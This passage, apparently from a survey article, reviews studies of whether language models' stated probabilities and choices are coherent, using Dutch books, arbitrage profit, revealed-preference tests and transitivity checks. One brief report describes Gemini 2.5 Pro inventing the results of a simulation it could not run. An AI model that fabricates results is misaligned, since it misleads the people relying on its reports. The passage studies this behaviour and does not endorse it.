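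In one especially incoherent case, the stated probabilities included 0.4000 for a return from −1 to 0, 0.3833 for a return from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 for a return from −1 to 1. The third should equal the sum of the first two, 0.7833, but it is 0.0334 higher. If a ticket pays one dollar when the return falls in its range, a bettor can buy the two narrow-range tickets for 78.33 cents and sell the wide-range ticket for 81.67 cents. The narrow tickets together pay exactly when the wide one does, so the bettor keeps 3.34 cents whatever the stock does. The three stakes total $3, so the arbitrage profit is 0.0334/3, or about 0.011.

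The most coherent of the fifteen models was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. Its average arbitrage profit was 0.0021, about a fifth of a cent per dollar staked. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, at 0.1994. Arbitrage profit equals the largest correction that the prices need, so on average at least one of Mistral's 14 answers would have to change by about 20 percentage points to make them coherent.

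Even GPT-OSS-120B's small average is far too large to be due to rounding. A bettor could guarantee at least 0.001 in 48 of the 100 cases, and at least 0.01 in six.

The fifteen models also included much newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and these were all less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B. This counts against the idea that models automatically become more coherent as they become more capable. But Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default reasoning settings, and they haven't shown that the ranking would hold if the questions were asked differently.

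### What makes the answers less coherent

They did vary the questions for GPT-OSS-120B, and small changes made a big difference.

| Change | Effect on arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| Ask all 14 questions at once | falls almost to zero |
| Ask about an event and its negation together | falls |
| Ask about two events together, neither containing the other | rises |
| State how often each range occurred in the 60 days | falls |
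| Tell the model to count those frequencies itself and start from them | rises a lot |
| Name the company | rises a little |
| Name the company and add a news headline about it | rises a lot |
| Add "I had coffee this morning, by the way" | rises |
| Add that the user's gut feeling is "around 70%" | rises a lot |

Some irrelevant remarks made the answers about ten times as incoherent, possibly because a remark about 70 per cent pulls every answer towards 70 per cent. If it raises the probabilities of both an event and its negation, the two can no longer add up to 1. It would cause less incoherence if it shifted the model's forecast for the stock instead, because some of the 14 probabilities would then rise and others fall.

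When the model saw all 14 questions together, the remaining sure loss was about what rounding would produce. The model can therefore make these probabilities consistent with each other, but it doesn't do so when it sees only one question. People who use a model for forecasts will rarely think to ask about every related event at once.

Random variation explains little of the incoherence, because 95 per cent of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions of the test. Averaging the five answers to each question reduced the incoherence only slightly.

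Incoherence also increased when the questions linked two stocks. Andrews and Sarkar showed the model both stocks from the same day and asked about 16 combinations, such as both returns being below −1. Including these answers raised the average arbitrage profit by 0.0024, more than the entire 0.0021 in the original test. Because adding questions can never lower arbitrage profit, they also compared sets of eight questions each. In one kind of set, four of the questions split a single event into all its parts, for example by combining "stock A is below −1" with each of the four ranges for stock B. Those four probabilities must add up to the probability of the event. In the other kind, the four combinations came from different events, so their probabilities did not have to add up in this way. The first kind of set gave an arbitrage profit about 0.001 higher. When the combinations linked two days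 instead of two stocks, the difference was about 0.002.

All of this evidence comes from one unusual task. Few people ask a language model for the chance that tomorrow's return on an unnamed stock will be between zero and one standard deviation. The experiments in the table also used only one model.

### Are coherent models more accurate?

Models with more coherent answers also tended to forecast better. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The rank correlation between incoherence and Brier score was 0.91, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy. Arbitrage profit varied by a factor of about 100, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some of the models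 may have learned about events in late 2025 during training, which could have affected their accuracy, but GPT-OSS-120B came out before the test period.

Part of this relationship is mathematically necessary. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and colleagues, 2025) showed that incoherent forecasts can be improved, on average across the events, regardless of what happens. In the stock example, we can do this for squared error by raising each of the two narrow probabilities by a third of 0.0334 and lowering the wide one by the same amount, which gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056. The paper had used a similar measure based on arbitrage, but it checked selected rules one at a time instead of everything that a set of forecasts implies.

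| Next day's return | Total squared error, original answers | Total squared error, corrected answers |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0.5405 | 0.5401 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5739 | 0.5735 |
| Anything else | 0.9739 | 0.9735 |

The corrected answers have a lower squared error in every state, so by that measure they dominate the original ones. The guaranteed improvement is only about 0.0001 per question, but it grows with the square of the inconsistency, so it would be larger for a model like Mistral Small 3.2. For the more coherent models, the correlation is probably due less to this improvement than to the fact that a model that reads the data well usually makes fewer mistakes of both kinds.

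### Three kinds of Dutch book

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested three rules, with ten sets of questions for each. They used questions that people might ask about politics, markets and technology. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the answers below, with each question asked in a separate chat.

| Rule | First question | Second question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% (*normalization*) | Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? | Will a candidate who is not a Democrat win it? | 50%, 55% |
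| An event is no more likely than one it implies (*monotonicity*) | Will Russia control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026? | Will it control at least 75%? | 60%, 80% |
| The same event has the same probability however it is worded (*extensionality*) | Will direct conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 3%, 10% |

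The election answers are like the two 51-cent rain tickets, because a bettor can sell the model both election tickets for a total of $1.05. In the India–Pakistan case, the bettor buys the ticket from the model for 3 cents under the first description and sells it back for 10 cents under the second.

The Donbass answers allow a Dutch book in which the size of the model's loss varies. The bettor sells the model the 75 per cent ticket for 80 cents and buys the 70 per cent ticket from it for 60 cents.

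| Share of Donbass that Russia controls | 75% ticket, bought at 80¢ | 70% ticket, sold at 60¢ | Model's net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | −$0.80 | +$0.60 | −$0.20 |
| 70% to just under 75% | −$0.80 | −$0.40 | −$1.20 |
| 75% or more | +$0.20 | −$0.40 | −$0.20 |

Filbry and colleagues put the same questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B. When they asked related questions in separate chats, the answers to more than half of the question sets broke the rule being tested, for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked them in a single chat, so that the model had access to its earlier answers, the share of sets that failed fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and one in 30 for Gemma.

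The high failure rates for separate chats don't measure how much a bettor could win, because a difference of one percentage point counts as much as a difference of fifty. Each monotonicity set also contained six thresholds, and one reversal was enough to fail. Some of the supposedly equivalent wordings weren't equivalent. Qwen gave a 70 per cent chance that courts would "block" new restrictions on mail-in ballots and a 60 per cent chance that they would "strike down" the restrictions. This counted as a failure, even though a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

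### Success, failure and further evidence

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested normalization on a larger scale. They gave sixteen models 60 short scenarios, such as a student taking an exam, and asked separately for the probability of the good outcome and of its negation. For fourteen models, the two answers added up to between 104 and 117 per cent on average. For the other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they added up to 95 and 92 per cent. To profit, a bettor would sell both tickets to the fourteen and buy both from the other two.

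Cho and Koshiyama's score is the probability of success plus the probability of failure, minus 100. They call a positive score optimism and a negative score pessimism, but swapping the two probabilities leaves the score unchanged. A model that gave every student a 95 per cent chance of passing and a 5 per cent chance of failing would score zero, however optimistic that was. They also report the average for each probability separately. GPT-5.4-mini's averages were both above 50 per cent, which looks more like overrating whatever the question mentions than like optimism.

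The score is still a useful measure of incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B's pairs exceeded 100 per cent by 6.3 points on average. A bettor stakes two dollars to collect that excess, so the arbitrage profit averages at least 0.03, about fifteen times as high as in the stock test. The comparison is rough, because the two studies asked for answers in different ways and Cho and Koshiyama left out answers of exactly 50 per cent. But it suggests that a model can be nearly coherent about a column of numbers and much less coherent about a student's exam. When a scenario stated the probability, every model repeated it, and the incoherence disappeared.

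The further training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot lowered these sums by 6 to 16 points in five raw-and-chatbot pairs of Qwen models, but raised them by 15 to 41 points in four such pairs of Llama models.

Cho and Koshiyama also tested five models on two other rules. The models rarely broke the *conjunction rule*, that "A and B" can't be more probable than A alone, failing on 0 to 10 per cent of items. This rule is a case of the monotonicity rule, which models often broke in the Donbass questions. They may have done better on the conjunction rule partly because adding a second condition usually lowers a probability a lot, whereas the chances of controlling 70 and 75 per cent of a region are close, so a small error can reverse their order.

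The models did much worse on another rule that Cho and Koshiyama also call monotonicity, which requires a probability to keep rising as evidence for an event accumulates, or to keep falling as evidence against it does. The models failed on 27 to 47 per cent of these items. This rule differs from the one about Donbass, and breaking it doesn't by itself allow a Dutch book. Suppose a model gives a startup a 60 per cent chance if its founder has five years' experience and 55 per cent if the founder has ten. That may be bad judgement, but the two probabilities apply under different conditions, and the laws of probability don't determine which should be higher.

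### Updating on evidence

Lewis's bookmaker profits from an agent that plans to respond to evidence in the wrong way. To test how well models respond to evidence, Filbry and colleagues invented proteins, told a model how a measurable property varied within each one, and then gave it a measurement. In one case, four proteins were equally likely before the measurement, which nearly ruled out two of them. The correct probabilities for the other two were 96.7 and 3.3 per cent. Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3 and 35.7 per cent when it had to answer immediately, and exactly the correct figures when it could reason first.

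The first pair of answers would expose the model to a sure loss if it had also used the numbers in the prompt to price bets before the measurement. It would have paid about 97 cents for a ticket on the likelier protein, refundable unless the measurement came out as it did, and would sell the same ticket for 64 cents afterwards.

Reasoning wasn't enough when the calculation had no exact solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly decided to run a simulation, but couldn't run one and invented the results. It gave one protein a probability of 85 per cent when the correct figure was about 26 per cent. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and gave 27 per cent.

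These tests need a correct answer to compare with. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, use a condition that doesn't. A model's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities it will give after updating, weighted by how likely it considers each possible piece of evidence. If D is the gap between the two, the largest share of its wealth that a bookmaker can take as a sure loss is

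D / (1 + D).

For a yes-or-no question, D is the difference between the two probabilities. With more than two outcomes, it is the largest difference for any set of outcomes.

Suppose a model gives a 60 per cent chance that a school will close tomorrow and a 50 per cent chance of snow tonight. The model will raise the chance of closure to 80 per cent if it snows and lower it to 20 per cent if it doesn't. The average of its later probabilities is 50 per cent, so D is 0.1, and the bookmaker can take 0.1/1.1, or one eleventh, of the model's wealth. If the model starts with $110, the bookmaker makes three trades, using tickets that pay $100 if the school closes.

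| Trade | If it snows | If it doesn't snow |
|---|---|---|
| Model buys a closure ticket today | −$60 | −$60 |
| Model sells a promise to pay tomorrow's price of that ticket | +$50 | +$50 |
| Model keeps the promise | −$80 | −$20 |
| Model sells a closure ticket at the new price | +$80 | +$20 |
| Net result | −$10 | −$10 |

The closure tickets that the model bought and sold cancel out, so it ends with $100 whether or not the school closes.

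The formula assumes that the model must always hold enough money to cover the most it could owe on what it has sold. After the first two trades it has exactly the $100 it needs, so the bookmaker can't use larger stakes. The same limit applies to any other set of trades. If the bookmaker takes a share L of the model's wealth, the best and worst payoffs on the bets made before the update can differ by at most 1 − L. The loss is at most D times that difference, so L ≤ D(1 − L), which rearranges to the formula.

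This condition constrains only an average, so a model can meet it despite errors that cancel out. Suppose another model correctly calculates a 50 per cent chance of closure from an 80 per cent chance with snow and a 20 per cent chance without, but will state 70 per cent if it snows and 30 per cent if it doesn't. The average is still 50 per cent, so the model passes. But Lewis's bookmaker could profit from the gap between 80 and 70 if the model also priced a refundable ticket.

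Reason and colleagues tested statistical models and neural networks for tables of data, not language models, but they cite a 2024 study by Falck, Wang and Holmes which found that language models broke a condition of this kind. Models that updated exactly by conditionalization passed, but the approximate methods people use in practice often failed, even when they were accurate. Some version of TabPFN, a neural network for tables, made the best predictions on seven of eight datasets, yet on the classification datasets it was at least ten times as incoherent as a generally less accurate method. So the close match between coherence and accuracy in the stock test may not hold elsewhere.

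They also found that incoherence can do harm even when nobody is betting against the model. Several formulas for choosing which data to collect next give the same answer if a model is coherent. For eight approximate models, two of these formulas disagreed on 26 to 80 per cent of decisions. In a simpler experiment, a model using one formula chose worse data than random selection would have, while the same model using the other did almost as well as an exact model. How much harm a disagreement did depended mainly on how accurate the model was, and the size of the incoherence didn't predict it.

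### Must a next-word predictor be exploitable?

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that this incoherence follows from how language models work. A model assigns a probability to each word that might come next, then a program picks the most likely word or draws one at random. Goldstein shows that even if the probabilities of the model's possible answers reflect a consistent view of the world, the answers it gives can be incoherent.

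Suppose A and B can't both happen, and the model is undecided among three hypotheses about their chances.

| Hypothesis | Model's confidence in it | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each hypothesis is coherent. The model gives the most likely answer to each question, which is 30 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B. For "A or B" it also gives 30 per cent, because two hypotheses assign that chance and their combined confidence of 0.6 exceeds the 0.4 for 70 per cent. The model therefore prices $100 tickets on A, B and "A or B" at $30, $40 and $30. A bettor who sells it the first two and buys the third makes $40 whatever happens.

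A person with the same uncertainty would average over the hypotheses and get coherent probabilities of 21 per cent for A, 25 per cent for B and 46 per cent for "A or B".

Goldstein makes a similar argument about choices. Suppose the model is undecided among four rankings of three options.

| Ranking, best first | Model's confidence in it |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
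| C, B, A | 0.2 |

The model assigns a total confidence of 0.6 to the rankings that put A above B, and likewise to those that put B above C and those that put C above A. If it gives the most likely answer to each question, it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, so a money pump works on it. A committee that votes on one pair at a time can end up in the same cycle. If the program instead draws answers at random, the model may give contradictory answers to the same question.

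Both examples work, but they don't show that every next-word predictor must behave this way. The argument applies only to a model that spreads its confidence over several answers, with less than half on the most likely hypothesis. A next-word predictor could instead put almost all its probability on "21%", "25%" and "46%" when someone asks about A, B and "A or B". Goldstein expects training to keep models uncertain, because uncertainty makes them better at predicting text. But developers also train models to give good answers, which can concentrate the probability on one answer. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95 per cent of the stock questions, so its incoherence in that test can't come mainly from spreading its confidence over many answers.

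Further training also blurs Goldstein's contrast between choosing the most valuable action and choosing the most likely description of an action. A model that picks the most likely words also picks the best action if training has made the description of that action the most likely one. Whether training can achieve this across many different choices is an open question, but the way the model produces words doesn't rule it out.

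Goldstein considers the reply that a model might have coherent internal probabilities that its answers don't express. Researchers have tried to read such probabilities from the chances a model assigns to "yes" and "no", or from its internal activity. Goldstein argues that these aren't beliefs, because beliefs work together with desires to produce sensible actions, while the internal probabilities only produce likely words. His argument relies on his claim that the model's resulting choices must be incoherent, so it is weaker if training can make those choices coherent.

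He also suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources away from a dangerous AI system. This would work only if the system kept accepting trades without noticing its losses, which seems unlikely for a system capable enough to be dangerous.

### Do separate sessions belong to one agent?

Goldstein accepts that his argument doesn't apply to a model that can see its earlier answers. If the conversation already contains 30 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B, a capable model can work out that "A or B" must be 70 per cent. In the experiments, models did far better when they saw related questions together, which supports his point. He therefore distinguishes two possible agents: the model, which is the same in every session, and the *context*, a single conversation that ends when the session does.

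If each session is a separate agent, a bettor who profits from two of them has only found a disagreement, as with Jack and Jill. But Jill's price for a rain ticket can't be inferred from Jack's, whereas GPT-OSS-120B's answers hardly vary between sessions. The session that gave 0.4000 for the narrow range would probably have given 0.8167 for the wide one if asked about that instead. Each session is therefore disposed at the start to give all the incoherent answers, even though it gives only one.

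On the other hand, a model's later answers in a conversation depend on its earlier ones. Goldstein compares this to resolute choice, and to a person who would otherwise bet incoherently but bets coherently when they remember their previous bets. The probabilities then depend on which question comes first. Suppose a model is first asked about a Democratic win and gives it 50 per cent, so it also gives 50 per cent to someone else winning. In another conversation, it is first asked about someone else winning and gives that 55 per cent, so it gives the Democrat 45. The answers within each conversation are coherent, but a bettor can buy the Democrat ticket for 45 cents in the second conversation and sell it for 50 in the first.

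The practical risk depends on who settles the bets. Someone who asks a few related questions in one conversation faces little risk, but a company that collects thousands of forecasts from separate sessions and acts on all of them bears the combined loss, whether or not we call the sessions one agent. Filbry and colleagues suggest that AI systems doing scientific research should keep an explicit record of their probabilities from one conversation to the next. If sessions consulted and updated the same record, there would be a much stronger reason to treat them as a single agent, and any incoherence between them would be easier to call a fault.

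## Do the choices that language models make avoid sure loss?

A stated probability can be used directly as the price of a bet, but a single choice, such as tea over coffee, is consistent with almost any set of preferences. Researchers therefore collect many choices and check whether one set of preferences could have produced them all. If none could, they can sometimes calculate how much money a trader could make from the inconsistency.

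### Shopping at changing prices

Economists developed a check of this kind for shoppers. Suppose a woman buys only rice and beans, by the kilo.

| Week | Price of rice | Price of beans | She buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2 | $1 | 4 kg rice, 1 kg beans | $9 | $6 |
| Second | $1 | $2 | 1 kg rice, 4 kg beans | $9 | $6 |

Each week she could have had the other basket and kept $3, so she seems to prefer the first basket in the first week and the second basket in the second week. If her tastes haven't changed, a trader could have her swap the second basket for the first in the first week and swap back in the second, charging her up to $3 each time.

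A basket is *directly revealed preferred* to another if the shopper bought it when the other cost no more. It is *revealed preferred* if a chain of these comparisons leads from one to the other. The *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference*, or GARP, requires that if basket X is revealed preferred to basket Y, then X cost at least as much as Y when she bought Y. The axiom uses chains because three or more baskets can form a cycle even when no two of them conflict.

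The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function, on which more of each good is better, ranks every basket bought at least as high as anything else the shopper could have afforded. Write pₜ for the prices on occasion t and xₜ for the basket bought, with a dot for the cost of a basket at given prices. The theorem reduces the question to finding a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each occasion, such that for every pair of occasions

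uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ).

We can read uₜ as the utility of the basket bought at time t and λₜ as the value of an extra dollar at that time. For the rice and beans, the two conditions are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −3λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible if both λs are positive, so no utility function fits her purchases.

When the numbers do exist, they give us a utility function:

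U(x) = min over t of [uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (x − xₜ)].

The inequalities ensure that U(xₜ) equals uₜ. Any other basket she could have afforded on occasion t costs no more than xₜ at those prices, so the term for t is at most uₜ, and so is the minimum. She therefore never passed up anything better. The other half of the proof, which shows that such numbers exist whenever GARP holds, is longer and harder.

### How much money is at stake?

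Failing GARP by a cent is less serious than failing it by a third of one's budget. The *money pump index* adds up what the shopper overspends around a cycle and divides by what she spends in total. For the rice and beans it is

[(9 − 6) + (9 − 6)] / (9 + 9) = 1/3.

The *critical cost efficiency index*, or CCEI, measures how far we must shrink the budgets to remove the contradiction. We count the other basket as affordable only if it costs at most a fraction e of what she spent. The CCEI is the largest e at which GARP holds, which here is 6/9, or 2/3. A consistent shopper scores 1 on the CCEI and 0 on the money pump index.

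Andrews explains that each index has a weakness. Suppose a man buys 3 kilos of rice and 1 of beans when both cost $1 a kilo. One kilo of rice and 3 of beans would have cost the same $4. Later, with rice at $1 and beans at $2, he buys that second basket for $7, although the first would have cost $5. His purchases violate GARP, and the money pump index is (0 + 2)/(4 + 7), or 2/11. But his CCEI is 1, because any cut to his first budget, however small, puts the second basket out of reach. The money pump index, on the other hand, can change sharply after a tiny change in purchases. If he had bought ten grams less rice the first time, the second basket would have cost more than he spent, and the index would have dropped from 2/11 to zero. Andrews proves that testers can avoid the CCEI's problem by drawing prices at random, since exact ties then almost never happen.

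Someone can also lose money to a trader while satisfying GARP. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of money pump, which correspond to two standards of utility maximisation. A standard stricter than GARP assumes that the dollar value of a good doesn't depend on how much money the shopper has. Suppose she buys three kilos of rice at $2 each and only two kilos at $1 each. The third kilo was worth at least $2 to her the first time and at most $1 the second, so a trader could sell it to her for $2 and buy it back for $1. GARP allows these purchases because she may have had less money the second time.

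Economists first used these measures to test how consistent people are. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) introduced the money pump index and applied it to records of households' food spending. The paper reported many violations, but the sums a trader could have extracted were mostly small, and after allowing for errors in the data it could not reject the hypothesis that the shoppers were rational. An earlier version, *Revealed Preference Tests using Supermarket Data* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2010), reported that most households were close to perfectly consistent but not fully so. Some of these departures may not be mistakes, since a family will buy differently in a week when it has guests. People are therefore often inconsistent but usually stand to lose little money by it, and a model that sometimes fails GARP is not unusual.

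### A nearly perfect score in 2023

Andrews describes an early test of this kind, in which Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 in 2023 to divide budgets between two goods in tasks about risk, time, other people's welfare and food. Its average CCEI was nearly perfect, above 0.997 in all four areas, and higher than people scored in comparable experiments.

Andrews cautions that the tests used only two goods and relatively few budgets. A model can also get a perfect score by always spending half its budget on each good. This satisfies GARP at any prices because it maximises the product of the two quantities. A score near 1 therefore doesn't show that the model weighed its options, although a trader couldn't exploit it in this task either way. The consistency may also be fragile. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen which found that GARP compliance fell substantially when prompts gave a model a specialised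 role, such as "biotechnology expert".

GARP is also a weaker requirement than expected-utility maximisation. Suppose tickets that pay $1 if it rains cost 60 cents, and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry cost 40 cents. A model with $5 buys seven rain tickets and two dry ones. Later the prices have switched, and the model, which now has $50, buys 20 rain tickets and 70 dry ones. These purchases satisfy GARP because the second set would have cost $40 at the original prices, when the model had only $5. But a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser buys more of the more expensive ticket only if it thinks the probability of that outcome is at least the ticket's price in dollars. The first purchase therefore implies that the model thinks the probability of rain is at least 60 per cent, and the second implies that it thinks the probability is at most 40 per cent. Andrews describes a condition by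 Echenique and Saito that detects such conflicts by testing beliefs and utilities together.

### When a model's choices vary

Most other studies ask a model to choose between two options at a time. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) used five sets of gambles from experiments on people, including one from Amos Tversky's work in 1969.

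| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Someone who ignores a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning will take the bigger prize from each neighbouring pair, and so choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. But the difference in chances between A and E is too large to ignore, so the same person may choose E over A. If so, a trader can start with them holding A and swap it for E, then D, C, B and finally A again, charging them a cent each time.

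A model may give different answers when asked the same question twice, so we need a definition of transitivity that allows for varying choices. Researchers use two such definitions.

- *A single ranking.* There is one ranking of the options, and for each pair the model chooses the higher-ranked option at least half the time.
- *A mixture of rankings.* The model draws a ranking at random for each question and follows it. Every ranking is transitive, but the one it draws can change.

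A model's choices can fit a mixture of rankings without fitting any single ranking, as with the model in Goldstein's example that is undecided among four rankings. This also happens if a model chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each 60 per cent of the time. The reverse can happen too. If a model always chooses X over Y and Y over Z, but chooses X over Z only half the time, its choices fit the single ranking X, Y, Z but no mixture. Every ranking in the mixture would have to put X above Y and Y above Z, so the model would always choose X over Z.

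Song and his colleagues tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They described each gamble in six formats, in both orders, and repeated every question ten times with different random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices. They then pooled the answers across seeds and orders and tested whether each definition of transitivity explained the results better or worse than a model that allows any choice frequencies. In 600 comparisons, they found substantial evidence against transitivity only 11 times, ten against a mixture and one against a single ranking. All 11 came from versions that Meta had trained further for conversation, and seven came from one of them, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Formatting also seemed to matter, since six of the 11 came from questions that gave chances as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize.

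This result is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks, because pooling the two orders makes the test easier to pass. If a model always picks whichever gamble comes first, then in the pooled data it chooses each gamble exactly half the time against every other, which fits both a single ranking and a mixture. The conversational versions may have failed more often partly because their choices depended more on the gambles themselves, and so they had more definite preferences that could conflict.

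### Portfolios

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B, to choose between portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Buchanan and Foster asked each question in two versions, with the order of the portfolios swapped, and for most tests used the difference between the answers to cancel out any bias toward the first or second position.

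After this correction the choices were very consistent. In every pair where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model gave that portfolio the higher probability. Transitivity held in all the scored cases for four models, in at least 95.7 per cent for seven more, and in 85.7 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. These results give little support to Goldstein's claim that next-word predictors are guaranteed to have intransitive preferences, at least for these simple options.

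All twelve were also averse to risk, but to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster described each model's choices by the formula

value = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. Their estimates of β ran from about 0.003 to 0.011. A model at the low end would choose a portfolio that returns 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 40 over one that returns 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10. A model at the high end would choose the opposite. Each could be perfectly consistent, so a client who delegates a decision may get very different portfolios from two equally coherent models.

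The other results were much worse. When the two portfolios were identical, most models gave nearly all the probability to one letter. Adding a third portfolio worse than both of the others changed how strongly the models favoured one of the original two. Gemma 4 31B's average score on this test corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. Llama 3.1 8B was the least affected, with a score that corresponds to a factor of about 1.2. These shifts in the odds often leave the preferred option the same.

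Buchanan and Foster say that picking one of two identical portfolios by its position has no economic consequence, because the client gets the same portfolio either way. That is true of identical portfolios, but a trader could exploit the same habit when portfolios are merely close. Suppose a model holds one portfolio and a trader offers to swap it for an almost identical one for a cent, always listing the swap in the position the model favours. If the model's preference for that position outweighs a cent, it will swap and then swap back, losing a cent each time. Yet its preferences might contain no cycle after correcting for order. That correction is sensible for finding out what a model values, but it removes from the results the weakness that a trader who controls the order would exploit.

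### The four axioms and the effect of reasoning

The models in those two studies answered without reasoning first. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared models that write out their reasoning with models that don't, using a test for each of the four axioms behind expected utility.

| Axiom | Example of the test | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $100 today or $105 tomorrow, asked in both orders | The answer changes with the order, or the model says it can't decide |
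| Transitivity | Which is morally better: a lie that saves a life, the truth that costs one, or a silence that costs one, compared in pairs | The three answers form a cycle |
| Continuity | $20 for certain, or a gamble between $30 and $10 whose chances change in steps of 5 per cent | The choice switches more than once as the chances improve |
| Independence | $20 or $30, then the same choice with a 33 per cent chance of $10 mixed into both | The preference reverses |

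Models that reasoned first satisfied the axioms more often across several model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues say that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality, and that using them in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded".

That conclusion seems to conflict with Buchanan and Foster's near-perfect transitivity scores, but the two studies measured different things. A model that favours the first option fails Tak's completeness test, whereas Buchanan and Foster subtracted that bias before they tested transitivity. Tak's questions also cover morality, money and time, so a model can't rely on one rule to answer them all.

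The improvement from reasoning is also less impressive for continuity and independence, because the prompts in those tests told the model to maximise its money. A model that can multiply a prize by its probability will then pass, whatever it would prefer without that instruction. The continuity test checks whether a better chance of $30 ever makes the gamble look worse. This isn't really a test of continuity, since, as Andrews points out, axioms of this kind have no content for a finite set of options.

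Completeness also means something different in these tests than in the debate over preferential gaps. Buchanan and Foster count a model as complete if it answers with one of the letters offered, while Tak and his colleagues require the same definite answer in both orders. An agent with a preferential gap could pass both tests by picking an option arbitrarily and sticking with it, because neither test checks whether slightly improving one option settles the choice.

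Reasoning didn't protect the models from one of the simplest sure losses. Tak and his colleagues asked for the most a model would pay for an object and the least it would accept to sell it. People usually ask for more than they would pay, which economists call the *endowment effect*. But Qwen3-4B, with reasoning, gave an average selling price below its average buying price, and other reasoning models showed a similar pattern. If a model really traded at those prices, a dealer could sell it the whole collection of objects, buy everything back, and keep the difference. Tak and his colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to be so helpful that they name prices that seem fair to the other side.

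### Ranking moral wrongs

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, studied choices with no numbers to compare. They asked models which of two briefly described wrongs was morally worse, each violating one of seven principles, including loyalty, fairness, sanctity and care for people's physical safety. They tested five models without reasoning on all 21 pairs of principles, at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices.

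They didn't have to repeat any question, because the model had to answer "1" or "2" and they could read its tendency to choose each option from the probabilities it assigned to those answers.

| Standard | Sets that meet it, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| A single ranking fits, with each choice agreeing at least half the time | 36 |
| A single ranking fits, with each choice agreeing at least 90 per cent of the time | 8 |
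| A mixture of rankings fits | 13 |

The models' choices fitted a ranking in 36 of 60 sets, far more often than chance would produce. If a coin toss had settled each of the 21 pairs, only about one set in 416 would have fitted a ranking, because there are 5,040 ways to rank seven things and more than two million ways to answer 21 questions. But the order was mostly weak. GPT-5.2 was the exception, with six of the eight decisive sets. DeepSeek V3.2 fitted a ranking in nine of its 12 sets, but in none of them decisively.

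The larger problem was the order of the two descriptions. In 26 of the 30 pairs of sets that differed only in order, reversing the descriptions changed the ranking or changed which choices broke it. In one of Grok's sets, violations of physical care fell from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad. No moral consideration could explain changes caused by order alone. Changes between levels of severity are easier to excuse because the descriptions themselves were different. Someone who usually ranks insults as worse than betrayals may still find a particular betrayal worse than a particular insult.

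### What averaging hides

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets. For four of the five models, the averaged choices fitted both a single ranking and a mixture, and the four models nearly agreed. All four put violations of physical care first and violations of loyalty last, as most people did in an earlier experiment. However, for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the model's separate sets.

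Averaging can create a ranking. Suppose a model compares three wrongs in pairs, and the table shows how often it calls the first of each pair worse.

| Comparison | One order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| B against C | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| A against C | 30% | 90% | 60% |

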